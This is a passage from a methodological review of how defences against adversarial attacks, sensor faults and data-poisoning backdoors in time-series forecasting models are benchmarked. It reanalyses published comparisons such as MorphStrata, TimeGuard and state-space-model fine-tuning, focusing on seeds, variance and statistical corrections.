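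The gains from tuning can be larger than those from a new method. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a preprint by Brigato, Morand and colleagues, tuned the linear forecaster DLinear on the Weather dataset and reduced its MSE at a horizon of 96 by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. Several earlier papers had compared their new models with an untuned DLinear, whose MSE was about 0.196. Part of the problem was an input history of only 96 steps, although DLinear's developers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also criticizes comparisons that use the same history length for every model.

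SensorFault-Bench gives the undefended baselines the same limit of 40 candidate settings as the defences. Equal numbers of settings don't mean equal compute, because trying one setting with PGD takes longer than trying one with ordinary training. A benchmark should report both the number of settings tried and the compute used, so that readers can judge whether the baseline would have caught up with the same computing time. SensorFault-Bench also fixes the history length, which is fair when a defence and its baseline share an architecture but may disadvantage some architectures relative to others.

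### Two critiques of forecasting benchmarks

Two recent studies question whether published rankings of forecasters mean much. Both measure clean error, but their objections apply to defences too.

*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in its searches, and found that slight changes to the setup could overturn the ranking. The 2025 preprint, which covers five models and more than 3,500 networks, shows how this happens.

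- On all 14 datasets, iTransformer had the lowest average MSE, 0.57 against 0.71 for the next model. Without MotorImagery, a dataset on which its error was less than half of any rival's, the lead shrank from 0.14 to about 0.003.
- On six datasets with four horizons, leaving out one horizon at a time produced three different winners.
- The developers of iTransformer had reported that it won 33% of comparisons. Averaging over the horizons and the four ETT datasets raised the figure to 71%.

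Brigato and colleagues also built a new model, iPatch, to show how easily a model can appear to be the best. It had the best average rank of six models, 3.07, but the Friedman test gave *p* = 0.95. In pairwise comparisons, they concluded that iPatch beats iTransformer because it won on 11 of 14 datasets, with *p* = 0.05. However, the exact two-sided *p*-value is 0.057, and with 15 pairs, Holm's limit for the smallest *p*-value is 0.0033. iPatch would have needed 13 wins to meet that limit.

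In their preprint, Brigato and colleagues anticipate several objections: the experiments were limited, they left out older models, and some models may be best on particular datasets. They reply that they wanted to show how fragile the rankings are, not to establish a final one. That reply is fair, but the last objection still matters to users. Someone forecasting signals like those in MotorImagery has a good reason to prefer iTransformer, regardless of its average over the 14 datasets.

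In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue that fair tuning and better data are not enough, because models also differ in details that papers rarely mention. One such detail is whether all series share the same weights (a global model) or each series also has some of its own (a hybrid model). TimeMixer is a hybrid and iTransformer is global. The table shows their MSE on Electricity at a horizon of 96, averaged over three seeds.

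| Comparison | TimeMixer | iTransformer | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally designed | 0.151 | 0.154 | TimeMixer |
| Both global | 0.180 | 0.154 | iTransformer |
| Both hybrid | 0.151 | 0.139 | iTransformer |

The standard deviations over seeds are 0.001 or less, so random variation between training runs does not explain the reversal. The reversal also occurs on Weather. Adding the hour and date to PatchTST's input had a similar influence, lowering its MSE on Traffic from 0.383 to 0.355. Replacing iTransformer's attention between series, its main innovation, with a simple layer left the error about the same on three datasets and lowered it on the fourth.

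Moretti and colleagues respond to two opposing views. The first is that fair evaluation on better datasets would solve the problem, and they answer that it would still credit the wrong component. The second is that competition between complete systems drives progress, as the ImageNet contest did for image recognition. They accept that it can, but reply that the resulting rankings are brittle and that one can learn little from them about why a model works. Their own evidence, from four datasets and mostly one horizon, is enough to show that hidden details can reverse a ranking, but not how often they do.

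Which view is right depends on the claim. A comparison of complete systems suits an operator who will install one of them unchanged. A claim that a defence causes an improvement requires everything else to be the same. Using the same architecture for the baseline removes most other differences, but the defence may introduce others. For example, a normalization layer may add weights for each series, as TimeMixer's does, and so turn a global model into a hybrid. Moretti and colleagues propose a model card that lists such choices. *TimeRecipe* (Zhao et al., 2026) tests individual components in more than 10,000 experiments.

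*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that competing for small reductions in average error may itself distract from forecasting quality. Better statistics don't answer this objection because they can only show whether a difference is real. The benchmark's designers still have to argue that the difference matters.

### What each claim requires

Papers often use "better" for three claims that need different amounts of evidence.

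| Claim | Evidence needed | Example from SensorFault-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The defence helps here | Paired differences from the undefended baseline on this dataset, over several seeds | Ensembles lowered MSE under the worst fault on Traffic by 0.033 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.056) |
| It beats B here | Paired differences from B, corrected for the number of pairs examined | Ensembles had a lower ratio than PGD training on Traffic, by 0.038 (*p* = 0.007) |
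| It is best generally | A lead over every serious rival on new datasets and architectures | None |

The second example justifies further testing but is not conclusive, because it is one of 21 pairs on that dataset and its *p*-value is above Holm's first limit of 0.0024. A new experiment planned around this one comparison could establish whether the two defences differ.

A ranking should meet the following standard. The last column gives the main reason for each requirement.

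| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Fix the claim, score, datasets and main comparisons before the first run | The average change and the average rank name different winners on the same results |
| Run enough seeds to detect the smallest difference that matters | Too few seeds make a useful defence and a useless one look alike |
| Retrain the baseline with every seed | A single unlucky baseline makes every defence look good |
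| Tune all methods equally and match their implementation | Tuning alone lowered DLinear's error by 15% |
| Release the result of every run | Readers could not otherwise re-rank the defences on the architectures they share |
| Give intervals for differences, corrected for the number of comparisons | Fault augmentation ranked first on Traffic with an effect that could be zero |
| Show that the attack is strong enough against each defence | A weak attack can reverse the order |
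| Confirm the result with fresh seeds and a second set of data | The first-placed method usually owes part of its lead to luck |

If seven defences are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best average over three seeds is expected to be 0.78 SDs better than the true value. Fresh seeds remove this bias, but not any bias from the choice of datasets. The second set of data should therefore come from new sources, or at least from a later test period, and nobody should have used it to design or tune the defence.

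A paper that claims only that a defence helps on one dataset can skip the second set of data and correct for fewer comparisons. It still has to meet the other requirements, except the one on attacks if it tests only random faults.

### What a ranking costs

The number of runs is methods × architectures × datasets × seeds. Comparing seven defences and a baseline on five architectures and four datasets takes 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 runs per seed, each with its own hyperparameter search.

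Suppose the smallest difference that matters equals the SD of the paired differences. A single paired test then needs about ten seeds for an 80% chance of detecting it (see the previous section). Eight methods make 28 pairs, and the stricter significance threshold of 0.05/28 raises the number to about 21 seeds, or 3,360 runs.

Screening the defences first takes less compute. In the first stage, the researchers run everything with three seeds and keep the two most promising defences. In the second, they run only those two and the baseline, with fresh seeds. This leaves three pairs to test, so about 14 seeds are enough.

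| Design | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once, 21 seeds | 3,360 | 13,100 |
| Screening, 3 seeds | 480 | 1,900 |
| Confirmation of two defences, 14 fresh seeds | 840 | 3,300 |
| Screening and confirmation together | **1,320** | **5,100** |

The GPU-hour estimates are based on SensorFault-Bench's 624 GPU-hours per seed, divided equally among the methods. Screening saves about 60% of the compute because it removes weak defences early and leaves fewer comparisons to correct for. The confirmation needs new seeds because the chosen defences probably scored above their true average on the screening seeds.

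The two-stage design can't rank the five defences it dropped, and it may drop the best one. If one defence is truly better than another by one SD of their paired differences, comparing them on three seeds gives the wrong order 4% of the time. This rises to 19% if the difference is half an SD. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping every defence that scores close to the cut-off.

Screening only on the small datasets would save even more compute, because Traffic takes over 80% of it. But fault augmentation had its best result on Traffic and middling results on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, so a screen without Traffic could have eliminated it. Using a single seed on Traffic would also save compute, and would at least detect large effects there, such as the harm from RevIN.

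## What published comparisons of defences support

A paper that proposes a defence usually compares it with an undefended model and with rival defences. The gap to the undefended model tends to be large, but the gap to the best rival is often small enough that retraining with a different seed could reverse it. The same table can therefore be good evidence that the defence improves robustness but weak evidence that it beats the best rival.

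### A large gap over an undefended model

In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) protect a Transformer forecaster with a moving target defence. The system holds a pool of similar models and answers each query with a random few of them, so an attacker can't tune a perturbation to one fixed model. To build the pool, they train one Transformer on clean data, copy it, add random noise to the copies' weights and fine-tune every copy on attacked inputs. A plain ensemble, based on the earlier Morphence method, adds noise to all the weights, while MorphStrata adds it to only one part of each copy, such as the attention layers or the output layer. Both average the forecasts of the copies they draw.

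The tests use weather data from Jena (JENA), the electricity load of a single meter (ECL) and the energy use of household appliances (AEP). The attacks are FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and BIM and PGD, which take ten. The budget ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. Each result is a root mean squared error (RMSE), given as mean ± SD over 30 "randomized trials". The table shows results for the largest budget. Its last column uses an SE of √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/30), which assumes the trials are independent.

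| Dataset, attack | Undefended | Plain ensemble | MorphStrata | MorphStrata minus plain, in thousandths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JENA, FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 | 230.7 (230.3 to 231.2) |
| JENA, BIM | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 | −1.6 (−1.9 to −1.2) |
| JENA, PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 | 8.1 (7.0 to 9.2) |
| ECL, FGSM | 0.298 | 0.159 | 0.150 | −8.3 (−9.0 to −7.6) |
| ECL, BIM | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.8) |
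| ECL, PGD | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 3.0 (2.6 to 3.5) |
| AEP, FGSM | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 | −3.4 (−3.5 to −3.3) |
| AEP, BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.2) |
| AEP, PGD | 3.865 | 0.083 | 0.079 | −3.8 (−4.1 to −3.5) |

The headline result is a 98% reduction in error on AEP under BIM, from 3.865 to 0.079. That gap is too large for any plausible variation between seeds to remove. Its cause is uncertain, however, because the undefended model was trained only on clean inputs, whereas both ensembles were trained on the attack later used to test them. The comparison lacks a control in which a single Transformer is fine-tuned in the same way. If that model also reached an error of about 0.08, the pool would add nothing on AEP except computing time. The MorphStrata pipeline for AEP under BIM takes 159 minutes, against under two minutes for the undefended model.

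The undefended error also looks easy to reduce by simpler means. The target ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data, so an RMSE of 3.865 means that the forecasts are far outside it. Clipping the forecasts to that range would reduce the error to about 1 or less without retraining.

The FGSM variant first adds random noise up to the full budget and then takes one gradient-sign step of 0.02. When the budget is 0.5, that step is 4% of it, so these rows mostly measure resistance to random noise. Under BIM on AEP, a fivefold increase in the budget raises either ensemble's error by less than 1%. This could mean that the defence works very well, that the attack fails against a changing pool, or that the forecaster barely uses its input. Errors on clean data would help rule out the last explanation, but the tables don't include them. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave attacks adapted to the defence for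 future work.

The paper's tables don't quite support its conclusion that the ensembles beat the undefended model in all conditions. Across all budgets on the three public datasets, the plain ensemble has a lower error than the undefended model in 35 of 36 conditions, and MorphStrata does in 31. Four of MorphStrata's five failures are on JENA under FGSM, where its error is up to 2.2 times the undefended model's.

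### A small gap between two ensembles

If the intervals are taken at face value, 35 of the 36 differences between the two ensembles are more than three standard errors from zero. MorphStrata performs better in 20 of these comparisons and the plain ensemble in 15.

But the intervals only capture what varied between the 30 trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say whether a trial retrains anything, and they describe one frozen starting model and a pool that stays fixed after fine-tuning. The SDs also look too small for retraining. The undefended model's SD on AEP under FGSM is 0.03% of its mean at the smallest budget, and a Transformer trained 30 times would probably vary much more. More likely, each trial draws new copies from the pool, new attack noise or new test windows. In that case the intervals compare one MorphStrata pool with one plain pool, and they can't show which method would produce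 the better pool if both were trained again.

The number of independent comparisons is then much smaller than 36. Each method has one pool for each combination of dataset and attack, which makes nine pairs. MorphStrata has the lower average error over the four budgets in six of the nine (sign test, *p* = 0.51). Even nine overstates the number of independent comparisons, because all the pools for a dataset start from the same trained model.

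MorphStrata's best case is AEP, where it wins at every budget under all three attacks, by 0.3% to 4.6%. If the error of a newly built pool varied with an SD of only 2%, the difference between two pools would have an SD of 2.8%, and none of these leads would reach two SDs. The largest gap between the ensembles is on JENA under FGSM, and it favours the plain ensemble by a factor of four. Variation of a few percent can't explain that gap, though a single failed fine-tuning run could.

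Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that layer-specific noise suits irregular series such as AEP and disrupts regular ones such as JENA. Their two synthetic datasets give this idea little support. On the irregular one, MorphStrata does slightly worse than the plain ensemble under BIM and PGD. On the regular one, it does 6% to 7% better under FGSM but 52% to 66% worse under PGD. Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that pools whose copies differ more in their weights resist attacks better. Across the nine pairs, the rank correlation between the change in weight distance and the reduction in error is 0.60 (*p* ≈ 0.10), so this link is worth testing but doesn't yet have strong support.

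To their credit, Bhardwaj and colleagues give the spread for every result, report the conditions in which MorphStrata loses, and use the same architecture and fine-tuning for both ensembles. They also say that the comparison depends on the dataset. The missing evidence would take little compute to collect. By their timings, one repetition of both pipelines on the three public datasets takes about 26 hours on a single graphics card, so ten would take about eleven days.

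### Thirteen backdoor defences without a stated seed count

Nguyen and colleagues compare TimeGuard, their defence against poisoned training data, with thirteen defences adapted from classification. Ten of these act before, during or after training, and three try to detect triggers at prediction time. The main tests cover three datasets, three architectures and four attacks.

TimeGuard trains each channel only on windows that it considers reliable. To start the pool, it keeps windows that pass two filters:

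- A model learns to reconstruct the past from the future, and TimeGuard keeps the windows on which it does well. The attacker's trigger only has to predict the false pattern, so the link usually doesn't work backwards.
- TimeGuard drops windows that closely resemble their nearest neighbours, because poisoned windows repeat the same pattern.

During training, the pool grows to half of the data. A new window must differ from its neighbours and have a low forecasting loss.

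Nguyen and colleagues report neither the number of training seeds nor any spread, so nobody can calculate an interval from their tables. An appendix that tests the defences under shifts in the data allows a rough estimate of the spread. Its "no shift" rows appear to repeat the main test on PEMS03 under the BackTime attack, but the numbers differ. The undefended FEDformer has a triggered error of 13.6 in the appendix and 10.8 in the main table, and the undefended TimesNet has a clean error of 22.0 in the appendix and 19.5 in the main table. If the rows do come from new training runs, the nine pairs of triggered errors imply an SD of about 7% for a single model.

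A defence that does almost nothing can appear to help if it is compared with a different baseline run. On FEDformer, the main results give IMS, which prunes a trained model, a clean error of 16.684 and a triggered error of 13.569. The undefended model in the appendix has errors of 16.688 and 13.577, so IMS probably started from that model and left it almost unchanged. The reported FDER (the combined rating of protection and clean accuracy) for IMS is 0.586, but this was calculated against a different undefended model. Against the appendix model it would be 0.500, the rating for no effect.

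With an SD of 7% per model, the difference between two defences averaged over three architectures would have an SD of about 6%. The table applies this 6% SD to five gaps under BackTime.

| Comparison | Result | Would the order survive retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGuard and PDB on PEMS03 | Triggered MAE 39.3 and 22.4 | Almost certainly; the apparent rerun gave 39.5 and 22.9 |
| TimeGuard and PDB on Weather | Triggered MAE 66.5 and 56.4 | Probably; TimeGuard led on all three architectures |
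| TimeGuard and PDB on ETTm1 | Triggered MAE 1.443 and 1.422 | It could easily reverse; PDB led on FEDformer |
| Fine-pruning and fine-tuning on PEMS03 | Triggered MAE 19.7 and 18.2 | Unclear |
| TimeGuard with and without both starting filters, PEMS03 | FDER 0.808 and 0.799 | Unclear |

Of the ten training defences compared with TimeGuard, PDB is the strongest on average. It plants a harmless trigger during training to override the attacker's. TimeGuard has a higher FDER than PDB in 35 of the 36 combinations of dataset, attack and architecture. The combinations share datasets and code, so the results aren't independent, but such a consistent lead is hard to attribute to chance differences between random seeds. TimeGuard ranks first among all eleven defences in 32 combinations. The four exceptions all use FEDformer, and in one of them (ETTm1 under BackTime) TimeGuard ranks seventh. Ordinary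 fine-tuning on trusted clean data beat TimeGuard in three of these four, so it is also worth testing for operators who run FEDformer.

The comparison with PDB, if anything, favoured PDB. Nguyen and colleagues gave it trusted clean data and the length of the attacker's trigger, which they admit is unrealistic, while TimeGuard had neither. TimeGuard's settings don't seem to explain its lead either, since its FDER stayed between 0.805 and 0.809 as the number of neighbours changed from 10 to 64.

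TimeGuard's component experiments support some parts of the design better than others. Making decisions for whole windows instead of single channels lowers the FDER on PEMS03 under BackTime from 0.808 to 0.507, and expanding the pool by loss alone lowers it to 0.586. Removing the starting filters has a much smaller effect, giving 0.795 or 0.796 without one of them and 0.799 without both. Random variation could easily produce these differences, so the results don't show that the filters help. In the same experiments under another attack, three SimpleTM rows have exactly the same errors as the FEDformer rows, which looks like a copying mistake.

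The claim that TimeGuard keeps clean error within 5% of the undefended model's holds on PEMS03 but not on ETTm1, where average clean error rises by 8% to 18%, depending on the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues find the prediction-time detectors close to useless, which is fair from an operator's point of view. They measure AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a triggered input a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector, IBD-PSC, has an AUROC of 0.047 on Weather with SimpleTM under the Random attack. It separates the two kinds of input almost perfectly, but gives the clean ones the higher scores. Reversing its output isn't a safe fix, because its AUROC on TimesNet is 0.573.

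Most of these checks are possible because Nguyen and colleagues report results for each architecture. They also tried an attack adapted to TimeGuard, which lowered its FDER to 0.744, and measured how much the defence increases clean error when the data are not poisoned (1.8% on PEMS03). Running the main comparison with multiple seeds would have been feasible, since training TimeGuard and PDB on PEMS03 takes about 5.4 hours per seed for all three architectures and one attack.

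### Fine-tuning a state space model on attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) defend Spacetime, a forecaster built on a state space model, which reads a series one step at a time and updates an internal state by mostly linear rules. They train it on clean data, generate attacks against it, and fine-tune it on the attacked inputs with the true future as the target. Unusually, they let the perturbation grow until a detector would raise an alarm, instead of capping its size.

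Anand and Pappas's main experiment forecasts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours and evaluates each model on 50 test points. They do not report the number of seeds or any measure of spread. They compare three fine-tuned models, each under its own kind of attack, by dividing the error under attack by the size of the attack. By this measure, attacks limited by a neural-network detector produce the most robust model, about 10% better than the model produced by attacks with an ordinary size limit (8.6% without rounding).

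Dividing the total error by the attack size favours the model that faced the largest attack, because part of the error was there before the attack. Subtracting this clean error first reverses the ranking.

| Limit on the attacks | Attack size | Clean MAE | MAE under attack | MAE under attack ÷ size | Added MAE ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network detector | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 | **0.354** | 0.281 |
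| Fixed attack size | 397 | 46.4 | 153.9 | 0.388 | 0.271 |
| Detector based on forecast error | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 | 0.457 | **0.261** |

Neither ranking is reliable, because error doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to attack size. A fair test would use attacks of the same size on all three models. The experiment also includes no result for the undefended model under attack, so the table can't show that fine-tuning helped.

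The appendix corrects both problems for three more datasets. It includes the undefended model and gives the attacks on both models the same size.

| Dataset | Clean MAE, before and after fine-tuning | MAE under attack, before and after | Error added by the attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121, 0.0127 | 0.0692, 0.0655 | 0.0572, 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62, 7.35 | 12.06, 10.10 | 1.44, 2.75 |
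| US births | 379.1, 366.1 | 380.3, 367.2 | 1.2, 1.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the error under attack by 3% to 16% on the three datasets. On river flow, however, the clean error fell by more than the error under attack, and on births the two fell by almost the same amount. These models became more accurate without becoming clearly less sensitive to attacks. Anand and Pappas attribute the lower clean error to reduced overfitting. Alternatively, the original models may not have finished training. Fine-tuning a control on clean data for the same number of steps would test this. Only the traffic result looks like a gain in robustness. The attack added 8% less error there after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because it comes from 50 test points and has no measure of spread.

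The strength of the attack is a further problem. Anand and Pappas also built an attack that needs no access to the model and essentially rescales the input history. It did far more damage than their gradient search, although an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without. On US births, the gradient search raised the undefended model's MAE from 379.1 to 379.5, while the simpler attack raised it to 922.4. On river flow, the gradient search appears to have lowered the error, from 10.62 to 8.89. These tests used the detector based on forecast error, so they don't directly measure the attacks in the table above. They are still a strong reason to try the simpler attack on the fine-tuned models, for which the paper reports only gradient attacks.

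Anand and Pappas's theoretical results don't depend on seeds. If the nonlinear layers pass their input through unchanged, the whole forecaster is a matrix *H*, and a perturbation of length 1 can change the forecast by at most the largest singular value of *H*. They use this to show how unstable internal dynamics can make the worst-case change grow exponentially with the length of the history or the horizon. Designers can check a trained model for such dynamics, though the exact formula covers only the linear case. The experiment on a third factor, the size of the decoder's state, is much less convincing. The errors were 4.04, 4.10 and 4.11 for sizes of 2, 3 and 6, and retraining could easily account for such differences.

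### Smoothing and adversarial training under later tests

Much of the work on defending probabilistic forecasters, which predict a distribution instead of a single value, goes back to two papers. Yoon and colleagues formally defined robustness for these models and applied randomized smoothing to them. Under their definition, a forecaster is robust at a given input if any sufficiently small change to that input moves the predicted distribution at every future step by less than a set distance. The definition also covers whether a forecast stays consistent when a few new, possibly corrupted readings arrive.

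Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to several related series and added the mini-max form of adversarial training. Their attacker may alter only a few series. This limit makes optimization awkward because each series is either altered or left alone, so they gave every series a probability of being altered and limited the expected number of altered series. Gradient descent can then train the attack generator and the forecaster together.

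Part of the support for smoothing is a proof, which doesn't depend on how many models were trained. The proof bounds how far a perturbation can move the forecast but not the forecast's error, so a poor forecaster can still be perfectly stable. The bound also quickly becomes uninformative as the perturbation grows. With ten series, Liu and colleagues' bound on the shift in the cumulative distribution reaches 1, the largest shift possible, once the perturbation is about a third of the noise level.

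In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the better defence depended on how many series the attacker could alter. SensorFault-Bench later tested related methods on random sensor faults, with three seeds and five architectures. Its results show how far the defences' benefits carry over to faults. They don't contradict the earlier papers, because a defence can work against attacks without helping against a frozen sensor.

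Adversarial training with PGD helped on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, but on Traffic it increased the degradation ratio with all three seeds. The 95% interval for the average change was about −0.002 to 0.038, so the harm is small and not quite certain, but these results are no reason to expect a benefit on Traffic. Smoothing made the Traffic forecasts less sensitive to faults, as measured by the ratio, but raised the error under the worst fault.

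Fault augmentation was designed for this kind of test, but its effect changed sign between seeds on both the Beijing and wind-turbine data. On the Beijing data, the three seeds give an interval of −0.38 to 0.21 for the change in the ratio. A paper that used only the second seed could have reported a large improvement.

Windmann and colleagues repeated the whole search with more than one seed and published every result. The results show that no defence in their benchmark works reliably on all four datasets, which readers could not have seen from the first seed alone.

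### The strongest claim each comparison supports

| Paper | Training seeds | Spread reported | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Not stated; the trials probably reuse one set of trained models | SD over 30 trials | On ECL and AEP, both ensembles have much lower error than a clean-trained model under the attack they trained on; neither ensemble is better overall |
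| Nguyen and colleagues | Not stated | None | TimeGuard resists the tested backdoors better than PDB on PEMS03, and probably on Weather |
| Anand and Pappas | Not stated | None | The fine-tuned models tested had lower error under one gradient attack on three datasets, partly because they were more accurate in general |
| Windmann and colleagues | 3, each with a new search | Results for every seed, and bootstrap intervals over architectures | PGD and noise training reduce degradation most on the Beijing data for four of the five architectures |
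| Yoon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, guarantees for smoothing | None needed for a proof | Not applicable | A small enough perturbation can move a smoothed forecast only by a limited amount |
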